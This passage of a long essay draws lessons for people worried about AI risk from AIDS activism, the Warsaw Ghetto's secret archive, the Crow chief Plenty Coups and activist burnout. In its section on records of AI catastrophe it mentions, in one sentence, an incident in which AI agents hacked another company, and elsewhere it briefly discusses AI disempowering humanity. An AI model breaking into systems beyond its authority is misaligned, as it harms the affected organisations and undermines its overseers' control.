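| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 3 a day |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 every nine years |

In reality, resistance to one drug sometimes brings resistance to others, and patients miss doses. But the example helps to explain the failure in Berlin. The patients in ACTG 155 had already taken AZT, and their virus had probably become resistant to it, so adding ddC gave them only one working drug. The example also shows how mediocre drugs could become valuable. In 1995 Abbott reported that combining its drug ritonavir with AZT and ddC had made the virus undetectable in some patients. TAG's members had heard so much hype by then that they didn't believe it.

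Harrington puts the number of Americans who died of AIDS in 1995 at 50,798, more than died in battle during the whole Vietnam War. Combination therapy became widely available in 1996, and by 1997 annual deaths had fallen by more than half.

### How much did activism speed up the drugs?

David France, who wrote a history of the movement, told Michigan Public that scientists would probably have found the treatment eventually, but that there is "no question" ACT UP made it happen sooner. He didn't estimate how much sooner, and the answer depends on which part of the process one looks at.

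Activists have the best claim to credit for access to experimental drugs. They designed the parallel track, and Fauci said publicly that he had come to agree with them. For several years, though, this mostly gave people earlier access to drugs that did not work very well. Their campaign for treatments against the infections that kill people with AIDS may have mattered more, because those treatments helped some patients survive until effective drugs arrived in 1996.

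The FDA could already approve drugs quickly. It approved AZT within about two years of the first laboratory tests, and four days before ACT UP's first demonstration. Conservatives and drug companies had wanted faster approval for their own reasons, as Finkelstein points out, so activists were asking for something a Republican administration already favoured.

The activists' influence on research funding is harder to trace. Senator Edward Kennedy used TAG's 1992 report as the basis for legislation to strengthen the NIH office that coordinated AIDS research, but the legislation came too late to have had much effect on the drugs of 1996. Earlier campaigns for bigger budgets may have done more, by helping to fund some of the research on the virus that drug designers relied on.

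Several companies were developing protease inhibitors by about 1990, two years before TAG turned to basic research, so activists did not invent them. TAG did influence how Abbott tested ritonavir, one of these drugs. Spencer Cox, a TAG member, proposed that everyone in the trial should be able to take an older drug of their choice, with half also receiving ritonavir and half a placebo, so nobody had to go without treatment to take part.

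Activism seems more likely to have brought effective treatment forward by months than by years. Even that would be a great achievement, because about 4,200 Americans were dying of AIDS each month in 1995 and the new drugs soon prevented more than half of those deaths. Each month gained would have saved roughly 2,000 lives in the United States alone.

If the FDA had granted every demand activists made in 1988, many people would still have died, because nobody had drugs that could save them. AI safety campaigners could likewise win better rules and more time and still have no solution to alignment. The AIDS case suggests that outsiders who are willing to learn the technical work can help with it, mostly by improving how researchers test their ideas.

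### Anger and despair

The sociologist Deborah Gould, a former member of ACT UP in Chicago, studied the movement's emotional life in *Moving Politics* (2009). She found that the movement had a strong norm against despair. At first this helped sustain action, because members encouraged one another to turn grief into anger, which they could act on by demonstrating. Barr similarly recalled that expressing anger together was "a really good replacement for just feeling scared all the time".

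In the early 1990s, as deaths mounted and drugs failed, more members despaired. Gould found that the norm then left them isolated. They could not easily talk about their despair with the people who would have understood best, and some blamed themselves and drifted away.

Schulman's interviews fit this account. She told Ordower that ACT UP had "no system for grief", although there were sometimes several memorial services in a week. Many of the people she interviewed had never talked about what had happened, and some had serious drug problems decades later. This doesn't prove the norm harmed them, since anyone who watched so many friends die might have suffered the same way. ACT UP did look after its members in some respects. It organised many of its protests through groups of ten to fifteen people, and some of these groups nursed members who fell ill.

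Anger worked well for ACT UP against officials who refused to meet patients, because those officials could change their minds. It was less useful by 1993, when the main obstacle was a virus that mutated faster than chemists could respond. Epstein suggests that activists may have turned on Fischl in Berlin partly because being angry with a researcher is more satisfying than being angry with a virus.

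### Those who died before the drugs came

Katrina Haslip became an AIDS educator in a New York prison, where she had fallen asleep listening to other women dying in their cells. After her release she campaigned to have women's symptoms included in the official definition of AIDS, which determined who could claim disability benefits. She died in December 1992, a month before the government announced the change. She had never qualified for benefits, but the new definition allowed thousands of other women to qualify. None of the eight women who sued the government over the issue lived to see combination therapy.

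Treatment still saved a great many people, including some who had been ill for years. Patients died at different times, whereas a solution to alignment might have to arrive before a single date on which everyone would be lost. Anything that kept a patient alive for a few more months therefore improved their chance of living until treatment arrived. In POZ's *HIV TAG Team*, Harrington recalls that many of his fellow activists died, but many others were able to go back to their normal lives, "which was the whole point".

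## Keeping records when rescue seems impossible

AIDS activists who were dying in the early 1990s could hope that a drug would save others. In Nazi-occupied Poland, some people kept working even after concluding that nearly everyone they wanted to save would be murdered. They wrote down what was happening and hid the papers. The best-known collection comes from a secret group in the Warsaw Ghetto that met on Saturday afternoons and called itself Oyneg Shabes, "Joy of the Sabbath".

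### A secret archive in Warsaw

Emanuel Ringelblum (1900–1944), who founded the group, was a historian and a relief worker. The historian Samuel Kassow describes in *Documenting Catastrophe* how both jobs prepared him. Ringelblum belonged to a circle of scholars who asked ordinary Jews to collect documents and folklore, so that future historians would not have to rely on unfriendly sources. His relief work taught him to organise people. When Germany attacked Poland in 1939, his brother-in-law begged him to leave Warsaw, but Ringelblum said somebody had to stay and organise help.

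At first he worked alone, writing down each evening what he had heard at the relief office that day. In May 1940 he decided to find helpers, according to his own account in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Oneg Shabbat*, and by November he had a formal group. About sixty people eventually took part, including communists, Zionists and religious Jews. Some interviewed refugees and risked catching typhus. Others copied documents by hand. Only a few people under the teacher Israel Lichtenstein kept the papers, and hardly anyone else knew where they were.

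The group used the Aleynhilf, a relief organisation that the Germans tolerated and Ringelblum helped to lead, as cover. The Aleynhilf employed most of the archive's staff, which kept writers and teachers from starving, and its budget paid most of the archive's costs. An interview with a refugee could pass as welfare work. To stay secret, the group left out some valuable people, including Ringelblum's teacher Yitzhak Schiper, and the Gestapo never found the archive.

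Ringelblum thought nobody could know yet what would be important, so the group collected almost everything, from diaries and official decrees to tram tickets and candy wrappers. In 1941 it began a 1,600-page study of Jewish life under the occupation, covering eighty subjects such as children, religious life and corruption in the ghetto. Members kept plenty of material critical of their own relief work.

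He also insisted that people write things down at once, because conditions worsened so quickly that each stage made the one before look pleasant. By late 1942, the terrible ghetto of 1941 seemed like a lost paradise. Kassow points out that survivors writing after the war would hardly have bothered to describe the ghetto's post office.

When the archive began, its members expected a Jewish community to exist in Poland after the war and hoped their study would be useful to it. By the time they learned otherwise, they already had an organisation, a routine and colleagues they trusted. Starting from nothing in 1942 might have been much harder.

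### The reports to London

In February 1942 Szlama Ber Winer, who had escaped from the death camp at Chełmno, told the group that the Germans were killing Jews there with exhaust fumes in specially converted trucks. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's *About the Ringelblum Archive*, the group then turned from its broad study to documenting the destruction of Jewish communities and telling others about it. It produced news bulletins as well as reports for the Polish government in exile in London, which the Polish underground was supposed to pass on. The Jewish Historical Institute has published four reports:

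| Date (1942) | Report | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March | *Events in Chełmno* | Winer's account of the camp |
| April | *The Second Stage* | A warning that total extermination had begun |
| June | *The Gehenna of Polish Jews* | The persecution since 1939, with tables of victims by town |
| 15 November | *Liquidation of Jewish Warsaw* | The deportations from Warsaw that summer |

The reports travelled slowly. The Polish underground used the group's information on Chełmno in its own report of 25 March. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's *The Ringelblum Archive*, the underground did not send that report to London until 23 June, and the reason for the delay is unknown. The Mémorial de la Shoah's *Alerting the world* says the group's first report reached London in April. That is possible, because an archive there holds a copy, but according to *The Ringelblum Archive*, it is not known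 when it arrived.

On 26 June 1942 the BBC broadcast a programme about the murder of Polish Jews and put the number of dead at 700,000. Ringelblum, who had spent months thinking the world was indifferent, called the broadcast "a great day for the Oyneg Shabes", according to B'nai B'rith's *Secret Shabes*. His colleague Eliyahu Gutkowski, who had helped to write the reports, wondered in his diary whether the killing might now stop, but thought it unlikely. The Jewish Historical Institute's *June 26, 1942. BBC informs about the extermination of Polish Jews* adds that the programme probably relied mainly on material from the Bund, a Jewish socialist party, so Ringelblum may have given his own group too much credit.

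Less than a month later, the Germans began the Great Deportation, sending more than 300,000 Jews from Warsaw to the death camp at Treblinka. The Polish government in exile later published a brochure with extensive evidence of the murders, but the people who received this information did not stop the killing. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the brochure had limited effect because many people abroad found it hard to believe.

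### Burying the papers and finding them

In the last week of July 1942 an emergency meeting ordered members to hand in everything for burial. Lichtenstein packed the papers into ten tin boxes with two former pupils, Dawid Graber, aged 19, and Nachum Grzywacz, aged 17. They buried the last boxes beneath their old school on 3 August, when the Germans had already blocked off a neighbouring street (Majchrowska 2019, *Monday, August 3, 4 p.m.*). Each added a testament. Graber wrote that they had buried what they "were unable to shout out to the world". He would have liked to see someone dig up the treasure, he wrote, but the three of them would not live to see it (translation in Melbourne Holocaust Museum, *Showcase 16*). He and Grzywacz probably died that summer. Lichtenstein died in the ghetto uprising of April 1943, with his wife and daughter.

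The group put a second batch of papers in two milk cans and buried them under the school in February 1943, then hid a third batch elsewhere just before the uprising. Ringelblum spent his last months in a crowded bunker outside the ghetto, writing a history of relations between Poles and Jews during the war. In a letter in March 1944, he worried that if nobody survived, nobody could find the archive. An informer betrayed the bunker that month. Fellow prisoners offered to try to get Ringelblum out of jail, but he would not leave his wife and son, and the Germans shot all three.

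Only three members of the group survived the war: Hersh Wasser, his wife Bluma and the journalist Rachel Auerbach. They had to press Jewish leaders to pay for a search of the rubble. In September 1946 Wasser led searchers to the site, where they dug up the tin boxes. Construction workers found the milk cans by accident in December 1950. Nobody has found the third batch.

The two recovered batches contain 35,369 pages. The Mémorial de la Shoah counts about 6,000 documents, so the sources that give 35,000 documents must be counting pages. Water ruined part of the first batch.

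Telling so few people where the papers were had protected the archive from the Gestapo, but a few more deaths might have left nobody to guide the search. According to the foreword to the Jewish Historical Institute's English edition, for decades hardly anyone beyond a small circle of scholars took an interest in what the searchers had found. Publishers in communist Poland cut the texts to suit the government, and readers elsewhere preferred stories of heroic fighters to accounts of daily life and moral breakdown. Historians eventually made good use of the archive, and Kassow doubts that Yisrael Gutman could have written his book on the Warsaw Ghetto without it.

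### The manuscripts at Auschwitz

At Auschwitz-Birkenau the SS forced a group of mostly Jewish prisoners, the Sonderkommando, to take bodies out of the gas chambers and burn them. The SS periodically killed and replaced these prisoners, so they had even less reason than Ringelblum's group to expect any of them to survive. Several of them buried manuscripts near the crematoria. Some also secretly photographed the burning of bodies in August 1944, and the camp's resistance smuggled the film out.

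Zalmen Gradowski addressed one of his manuscripts to its finder and asked him to search every inch of the ground, because other prisoners had buried papers there. He died in the Sonderkommando's revolt at Auschwitz in October 1944. Investigators found the manuscript in March 1945, a few weeks after Soviet troops reached the camp, and other prisoners' writings were found as late as 1980. The last was by Marcel Nadjary, a Greek Jew who wrote in November 1944 that he did not expect to live. He survived, and died in New York nine years before anyone found his text.

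Gradowski had no organisation behind him and could not send reports abroad. He wrote partly about his own family, whom the SS had murdered on arrival. Surrounded by death every day, he could no longer cry for them, and he hoped a stranger who read his words would.

### Four reasons for bearing witness

Bearing witness means recording, for later readers, events that one cannot stop. People in Warsaw and Auschwitz did this for several reasons at once, and not all of those reasons depend on the same kind of reader.

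| Reason | Reader needed |
|---|---|
| Warning outsiders | Someone who gets the message in time, believes it and can act |
| Enabling later justice | Investigators and courts, while the culprits are alive |
| Denying the killers control of the story | Anyone willing to read it, even generations later |
| Doing right by the dead | Possibly nobody |

Warning is the hardest purpose for a record to serve. The reports of 1942 had to get past the Germans, the underground's delays and the disbelief of people in London, and even readers who believed them might have been unable to help. Records kept for later justice have more time to be useful, but somebody has to defeat the killers first. Gustawa Jarecka, a writer whom Ringelblum asked to describe the Great Deportation, compared the record to a word that a dying murder victim writes on the wall to identify the killer. She thought the record probably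 would not help the victims. She had finished no more than the introduction when the Germans deported her and her two children.

In the Majdanek camp in 1943, Schiper told another prisoner that if the murderers won, they would present the destruction of the Jews as a glorious achievement or wipe out all memory of them. He also feared that nobody would believe a Jewish account. Ringelblum was confident that people would, given enough evidence. A record made to convince later readers can go unread for a long time, as the archive did, but someone must eventually read it.

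It is less clear whether a record must be read to do right by the dead. Before the war, Ringelblum had written about obscure eighteenth-century Jewish jesters and listed their names so that people would remember them. In the ghetto, he wanted to honour the quiet heroism of ordinary people who fed their families and looked after their neighbours' children. Someone who thinks the dead deserve an honest account may feel bound to write one even if nobody will ever dig it up, and may get some comfort from writing it. Jarecka thought that writing also preserved a person's individuality on the brink of death.

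But the writers must have wanted more than this. Lichtenstein asked for people to remember his wife, a painter, and his small daughter. Grzywacz wrote, "Remember: my name is Nachum Grzywacz." Gradowski wanted a stranger to weep. They wrote without knowing whether anyone would read them, but they hoped someone would, and Lichtenstein said in his testament that he believed the Jewish people would survive.

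### Who would read the records of an AI catastrophe?

These writers were victims of a mass murder already under way, and most had no chance of escape. AI researchers are free to speak and to leave, the catastrophe they fear may never happen, and some are well paid to build the technology. The courage and suffering of the two groups are not comparable, but the limited question of what a record needs to be useful applies to both.

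In his "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a better look on our tombstone" if humanity died after the managers of the fatal AI project went ahead despite a warning. He ranked a serious but failed attempt to produce such a warning second, and no attempt at all last.

This makes sense under his technical definition of dignity, because a warning might work. The tombstone is harder to defend, because tombstones are for visitors and human extinction would leave none. An AI that outlived us might store every document we ever wrote without caring about any of them. Of the four reasons for bearing witness, only doing right by the dead could still apply, and only in the sense that doesn't require a reader. That may satisfy people who value the attempt for its own sake, but it gives them little reason to keep careful records.

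A record written for posterity will have readers only if humanity survives, so it should contain what survivors could use. AI safety workers and companies are already producing such records. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, each published a report on the incident. Jacob Coxon and Mrinank Sharma publicly explained why they left Anthropic.

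All of these can serve as warnings now. An incident report lets other developers check their own systems for the same weakness and gives officials specific grounds to act. It reaches readers within hours, whereas the report on Chełmno took months, so the main obstacles are disbelief and unwillingness to act. After a long run of incidents without lasting harm, people may also come to expect that the next one will be harmless.

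A resignation statement can be informative even if it contains no new facts, because it shows that someone has given up a good job, and it may get more attention than a technical report. But a later investigator would learn very little about what went wrong from a prediction that AI could kill everyone. They would want to know what the test results were, who saw them and who decided to continue. Departing employees often can't reveal this without breaking promises of confidentiality, but they can write it down while they still remember it and keep it for a court or regulator that is entitled to ask.

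Such evidence would matter most after a lesser catastrophe, one that killed many people but left governments and courts standing. The developer would hold most of the logs and have an interest in how people explained the disaster. Dated accounts by outsiders and employees would make it harder for the developer to claim that nobody could have known. These accounts would be more convincing if they included facts that embarrassed their authors, as much of the Warsaw archive did, and if somebody other than the developer kept a copy.

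## Plenty Coups, the Crow and radical hope

Plenty Coups (1848–1932), the last great chief of the Crow, told his life story to a white writer in the late 1920s. He stopped at the point where the buffalo disappeared, over forty years earlier, because after that "nothing happened". This left out more than half of his life. The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote a short book about what Plenty Coups might have meant. Lear saw in the chief's conduct what he called radical hope, which is hope for a future good that people cannot yet describe because they lack the concepts for it.

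Unlike Szilard and the abolitionists, who were trying to stop something, Plenty Coups expected the Crow way of life to end no matter what he did, and he worked on what might come afterwards.

### The Crow lose the buffalo

The Crow lived in the Yellowstone country, in what is now Montana and Wyoming. They followed the buffalo herds and fought to keep the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho out of their hunting grounds. War was part of everyone's life. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, found that girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploits and that people prayed mainly for success in battle.

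A warrior earned honour by "counting coups", or performing recognised acts of daring, such as striking an enemy with his coup-stick, taking a living enemy's weapons or stealing a horse tied up inside an enemy camp. Plenty Coups's Crow name, Alaxchiiaahush, means "many achievements". According to Shuvera's *The Chickadee Dream*, Plenty Coups's grandfather chose the name after dreaming that the boy would have a long and courageous life.

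The Crow sided with the United States against the Sioux. In June 1876 Plenty Coups fought under General Crook at the Rosebud, where he had two horses shot under him, according to Time's *Books: Aborigine*. He later said the Crow chose the American side because they thought it was the only course that might "save our beautiful country for us", not because they loved the white man or hated the other tribes.

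The Crow kept only a small part of their land. A treaty of 1851 had recognised well over 30 million acres as theirs. Another in 1868 left them about 8 million, and the government acquired most of that through cessions and sales between the 1880s and 1904. By the time the railway reached the area in 1882, hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo, and the Crow came to depend on government rations. In 1884 the government confined them to the reservation. It banned war between tribes and began to treat stealing a neighbour's horses as a crime.

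Plenty Coups took up farming and urged others to do the same. He encouraged young Crow to go to university, because he thought white people could no longer use their knowledge to oppress the Crow once the Crow had it too. He also led delegations to Washington to oppose further loss of land. In 1920 Congress divided most of the remaining reservation among members of the tribe instead of opening it to settlers, though white ranchers later leased or bought much of it.

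In September 1909 Plenty Coups took part in what Dixon, in *The Vanishing Race*, called the last great Indian council. The book's title reflected a mistaken belief, common among outsiders at the time, that the Crow and other tribes were dying out.

### What "nothing happened" could mean

Frank Linderman, a Montana writer and friend of Plenty Coups, published the chief's life story in 1930. He worked through an interpreter and checked the translation using sign language, in which he was expert. The Montana Historical Society calls Linderman "absolutely trustworthy", which is too strong for any record of a translated conversation. Linderman reported that Plenty Coups would not talk about life on the reservation. The chief told him that the Crow lost heart when the buffalo disappeared and never regained it. He then said, "After this nothing happened", the phrase that caught Lear's attention.

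Lear, who died in 2025, was a philosopher and psychoanalyst. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he recalls hearing the historian William Cronon quote the remark at a lunchtime talk in the late 1980s. It upset him, but he forgot it until it came back to him on a walk ten or fifteen years later. He decided to ask what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true.

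In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) suggests taking Plenty Coups's remark almost literally. For the Crow, something counted as an event because of its place in a life of hunting and war. Once that life ended, people still ate, married and died, but nothing they did could count as an achievement or a failure in the terms they had grown up with. Lear sets aside the more obvious reading, that Plenty Coups was describing depression, because it treats the remark as a symptom and ignores the possibility that he was right about his situation.

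Lear works this out using the coup-stick. A warrior could plant his stick in the ground before an enemy, and then had to hold that spot or die there. Lear thinks the practice mattered so much because the Crow were nomads. Their hunting grounds moved with them, so they needed a way to make enemies recognise a boundary wherever it was. On the reservation they had no boundary to defend in this way and no enemy to recognise it. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but nobody, including him, could take this as counting coups.

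Lear compares two customers who want a buffalo burger. The first goes to her usual restaurant and can order one, but the kitchen can't fill the order because there are no more buffalo. The second lives in a time when restaurants no longer exist, so she can say the same words, but nothing she does would count as ordering. A defeated warrior was like the first customer, because he had tried and failed, while the Crow after 1884 were like the second.

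This affected people who had never gone to war. Parents had prepared boys to be warriors and girls to honour warriors, and now nobody knew what to prepare children for. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

The full statement in Linderman's book makes the literal reading harder to accept. Plenty Coups went on to say that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did, and had seen "what happened to us when the buffalo went away". He was acknowledging that something did happen, and may simply not have wanted to repeat a miserable story to a man who had watched much of it. Lear can reply that he never claimed to know what Plenty Coups meant, but then his book tells us more about a possible kind of loss than about Plenty Coups himself. A historian who taught the book to graduate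 students recalled on Leiter Reports (2025) that the class discussed whether it was history at all.

### The chickadee

When he was nine, Plenty Coups went into the woods alone to seek a vision, as Crow boys did. He dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee lived. In Crow tradition, the chickadee was small and weak but had a strong mind and learned by listening to others.

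Plenty Coups told the dream to the elders. Yellow-Bear, whom the Crow considered the wisest, took the storm to mean that white people would overrun the country and the buffalo would vanish. He said that the tribes that had fought the white man had all been beaten, but that the Crow might "escape this and keep our lands" by listening as the chickadee listens. The political theorist Bonnie Honig, whom Shuvera quotes, calls the dream a "public thing". Plenty Coups did not have to keep up his hope alone, because the elders had interpreted the dream and the tribe had adopted it.

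The Crow understood the dream to mean that their old life would end and that there would be something worth having afterward if they paid attention, but they didn't learn from it what that would be. Lear calls this hope radical because it aims at a good that the hopeful person lacks the concepts to understand.

It also required a different sort of courage. A Crow warrior had known what courage was because there was a standard example, planting a coup-stick and refusing to retreat. Lear turns to Aristotle, who also associated courage mainly with battle but defined it more generally as a mean between cowardice and rashness. On the reservation, Lear suggests, a coward would refuse to look at what had happened, and a rash man would lash out because it felt better than doing nothing. A courageous person would face the loss and still take risks for the sake of something good, without being sure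 what it was. Philosophers would call this a thinner concept of courage, since it no longer specifies any particular act.

Lear defends the hope on the grounds that people often want things they do not fully understand, and that no culture has a complete list of what is good. Even after the Crow lost their own ideas of a good life, another good life might still have been possible. To despair, they would have had to claim to know that nothing good could come, and they did not know that.

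This shows that Plenty Coups was entitled to hope, but not that his hope was likely to come true. Lear doesn't need the stronger claim, because he is defending an attitude rather than making a forecast. Readers therefore can't use his argument to estimate their own chances of getting through a catastrophe.

The dream is also weak evidence that anyone foresaw what happened. Plenty Coups described it to Linderman about seventy years later, when the outcome was known. Former Soviet dissidents reinterpreted their own diaries after a much shorter time.

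### Had the old life become unintelligible?

In 2009 *Philosophical Studies* published comments by two philosophers and a reply from Lear. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Dreyfus (2009) accused Lear of confusing two kinds of loss. If the person you love dies, your old life becomes impossible, but you can still long for it. If you fall out of love, you may no longer understand what you saw in the person, and having them back would be embarrassing. Dreyfus argued that both of Lear's restaurant customers have suffered only the first kind, since either could miss buffalo burgers. To suffer the second, a customer would have to become a vegetarian who finds it inconceivable that anyone would want a buffalo burger.

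Dreyfus tested this on the US government's burial of an unknown First World War soldier at Arlington in November 1921. Plenty Coups represented the Native American tribes at the ceremony and left his war bonnet and coup-stick at the tomb. Dreyfus asked whether Plenty Coups meant that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he could no longer see why anyone would fight and scalp people over territory.

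The evidence favours the first answer. Plenty Coups had urged young Crow men to enlist in that war, and he gave his coup-stick to a soldier who had died in it. He also told Linderman that he had not shared half of what he could say about war and stealing horses. He evidently understood his old life very well and was proud of it.

In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, Lear (2009) answered that he meant a practical loss, which people overlook because they treat the problem as theoretical. An old man who can explain perfectly what counting coups was still can't use the idea to decide how to spend tomorrow. This is a natural reading of Lear's original point. It makes his claim less dramatic than Dreyfus wanted, but it fits what Plenty Coups said and did.

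Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, asked what it means for a culture to be annihilated and for a nation to go on. Both questions are hard to answer for the Crow. Charles Taylor (2007), in *A Different Kind of Courage*, an admiring review of Lear's book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that many Crow people survive but "their culture is gone". Yet according to *Radical Hope* (2009), a review in the journal *Practical Matters*, Lear himself ends with a ceremony for returning warriors that had lapsed and that the Crow later revived. Perhaps the culture died and its descendants built something new from the remains, or perhaps it survived and Lear mistook the end of one set of practices for the end of everything. His argument depends on the loss being nearly total, because people who still have other ways to live well can hope for goods they already understand.

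### How Crow readers responded

When Lear spoke about the book at Little Big Horn College, on the Crow reservation, a tribal elder interrupted him within thirty seconds to ask, "Who are your people?" Lear said he was Jewish. People in the audience then wanted to know how the Jews had survived, because they weren't sure the Crow would still exist in fifty years.

Lear later helped bring about an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum. Nina Sanders, who is Crow, curated it, and at the celebration a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups that day. Lear thought this was the kind of good that Plenty Coups could have hoped for but never imagined.

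These stories come from Lear, and people who disliked his book had less reason to become his friends. The publisher's page is also a poor guide to criticism, since publishers select praise. It includes a thoughtful comment from Mervyn Tano of the International Institute for Indigenous Resource Management, who thinks the problem continues. He writes that a tribal water specialist may be excellent at the job and take part in ceremonies without knowing how to make the ideals of that role part of who they are.

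An Indigenous reader could fairly object that Lear's question draws attention away from those who caused the loss. People killed off the buffalo, and the government chose to take the land. Lear acknowledges that critics might find this sort of hope too complacent about the evil done to the Crow. He defends Plenty Coups, without excusing the government, by answering that this hope was still a remarkable achievement because it avoided despair.

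### Hope or wishful thinking?

Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the United States government. He had a strong case, given how often it broke its treaties, and Taylor concedes that Plenty Coups's policy could look like collaboration. Lear says both men deserve respect and does not choose between them. Taylor thinks Lear's argument favours Plenty Coups anyway, because real courage requires seeing the situation clearly.

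Plenty Coups did pass some tests that wishful thinkers fail. He accepted that the buffalo were gone, he never fully trusted the government, and his hope led him to do things that could help, such as hiring lawyers. By contrast, many followers of the Ghost Dance of 1890 expected the dead and the buffalo to return and white people to disappear. They could describe in detail the good they wanted, but dancing could not bring it about.

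A vague hope is harder to refute than a detailed one, though, which is a weakness as well as a strength. If almost any life the Crow went on to have could count as the promised good, only their extinction could have proved Plenty Coups wrong. *Radical Hope, Despair and Time*, a chapter on Nietzsche and later philosophers, explores how radical hope seems to converge with despair. This makes sense, since both give up on every good the person can name.

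Plenty Coups hadn't given up all his ordinary hopes. He wanted to keep the land, and in Linderman's book, now published as *Plenty-coups*, he says he wants his people to be healthy and "to become again the race they have been". He understood what he was hoping for, and these hopes explain most of what he did in Washington. Radical hope may have helped him believe that a Crow life on that land would be worth living, but he didn't need it to see why losing the land would be bad.

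Taylor doubts that people can sustain such a hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them. Plenty Coups's hope was about the future, so it could be disappointed, unlike Václav Havel's, which did not depend on how things turned out.

### Would the hope have been justified if the Crow had not survived?

Taylor writes that, for Lear, the outcome showed that Plenty Coups's hope was courageous. This can't be quite right. Even if Congress had taken the whole reservation in 1910, Plenty Coups would still have faced the same facts in the 1870s and reasoned about them just as well. Later events determined only whether his policy succeeded, because his courage and the reasonableness of his hope depend on what he knew at the time.

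It is also hard to judge how much the Crow's survival owed to cooperation. The Cherokee followed the chickadee's example of learning from others at least as closely. They adopted farming, a written constitution and a newspaper, and won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832, but the government still drove most of them from their land. The Sioux, who fought, also survived as a people. Plenty Coups's diplomacy may have helped the Crow keep more land, but a philosopher looking for an example of justified hope was always more likely to choose a people who had survived, which is a form of survivorship bias.

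### What radical hope offers people worried about AI

An essay in The Point, an American magazine, applies Lear's account to AI. Its main example is merit. We praise and reward people partly for work that is their own, and AI makes it easy to pass off a machine's work as one's own. The essay goes beyond the usual complaint that this helps people cheat, and warns that the idea of cheating may itself stop making sense to people who grow up collaborating with machines on everything, much as stealing horses stopped being an achievement for the Crow.

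This is a real possibility, but AI would have to change a great deal of human life to produce a loss like the one Lear describes. Taylor points out that a violinist who could never give another concert could still be a good parent or work for a political cause, because modern lives have many parts that don't depend on one another. People also keep up some practices after machines surpass them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play chess and admire those who are good at it. Counting coups was more fragile than chess because it needed a real enemy.

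Radical hope fits a future in which people survive but their skills and ambitions no longer mean what they did. Someone whose profession has lost its point could, like Plenty Coups, admit the loss and stay alert for a kind of life that nobody can describe yet. Environmental ethicists have borrowed the idea for a similar reason, since people will have to live in a warmer world.

It fits less well if people survive but lose control of their future. *Levels of Doom*, a short post, argues that "doom" is ambiguous between extinction and this outcome, which it calls disempowerment. The Crow had lost most of their power, but they could still lobby Congress, hire lawyers and appeal to Americans who felt some shame about breaking treaties. An AI that controlled the world might leave people no such options. If it also made their position permanent, they might still find new ways to live well, but only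 within limits they could never change.

Radical hope depends on there being survivors, so it does not apply to extinction. Plenty Coups could accept the end of the old Crow life because there would be Crow people to live the new one. One of them, Nina Sanders, was later told that she had counted coups. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to discover what the unknown good was.

Lear discusses human extinction in *Imagining the End* (2022). He describes an academic who told an audience worried about environmental catastrophe that we will not be missed, and got a laugh. The remark is trivially true, because as far as we know only humans could miss humanity in the way we miss one another. But it also suggests that we don't deserve to be missed, and Lear sees this as a way of avoiding grief. Mourning something requires recognising that it was good. Imagining the loss in advance can remind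 people working against extinction of what they are trying to protect, but it won't console them if they fail.

The essay in The Point reaches a similar conclusion about the worst cases. Some AI enthusiasts talk of humanity merging with machines or giving way to them, and the essay argues that this would destroy the abilities people need to form ethical ideas. It therefore advises readers to preserve human thinking and language now rather than rely on something like them returning later. Its modest proposals, such as reading groups that ban digital technology, might protect a culture of reading but would do little to stop a dangerous AI system.

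S. J. Beard, a philosopher who spent a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote *Existential Hope* for people facing such risks. According to Stephen Cherry's 2025 review in the *Church Times*, the book bases hope on the courage to face problems, the curiosity to understand them and the compassion to work on them with others. That kind of hope is useful while a catastrophe can still be prevented. Plenty Coups could not have stopped the settlement of the West, so he lost little by planning for life after it. AI developers are still deciding what to build, so anyone who adopts his attitude too early may stop resisting an avoidable loss.

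## How long campaigns kept people from burning out

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by prolonged strain at work. Thomas Clarkson may have had it when he withdrew from the campaign against the slave trade in 1794, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had partly burned himself out working on AI risk. People also leave causes in good health because they have found something better to do, and some stay for years after they have stopped being much use. Much of the research on long-term activists measures only whether they stayed, so it is limited evidence about burnout.

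### Who stays and who leaves

In the 1964 Freedom Summer project, college students went to Mississippi to register Black voters. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but didn't turn up. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other participants.

McAdam completed a follow-up study in 1986, according to Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America*. The volunteers had gone on to do much more left-wing activism than the no-shows. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, a discussion of his book on the project, says he used regression analysis to separate the effect of the summer in Mississippi from other influences. This is better evidence than most, but people with many activist friends in 1964 would probably have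 stayed more active whether or not they had gone.

The summer campaign gave its volunteers a lasting commitment, but their persistence left them somewhat isolated. McAdam calls them "idealists in a cynical age" in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Personal costs of activism*. The campaign wore out its organisers more quickly. *Activism and strain on organizations* quotes McAdam's description of the summer as "ultimately debilitating" for the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, whose staff had worked for months without a break.

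Other researchers have mostly studied one kind of activist at a time. In *The Persistent Activist*, Downton and Wehr (1997) followed the experience of thirty peace activists in Colorado. In *Persistent Pacifism* (1998), they used long interviews with thirty persistent activists to build a theory of commitment that covers how people become available for activism and how their social and political surroundings affect whether they stay. But without interviews with people who quit, it is hard to tell which of the persisters' habits helped them stay.

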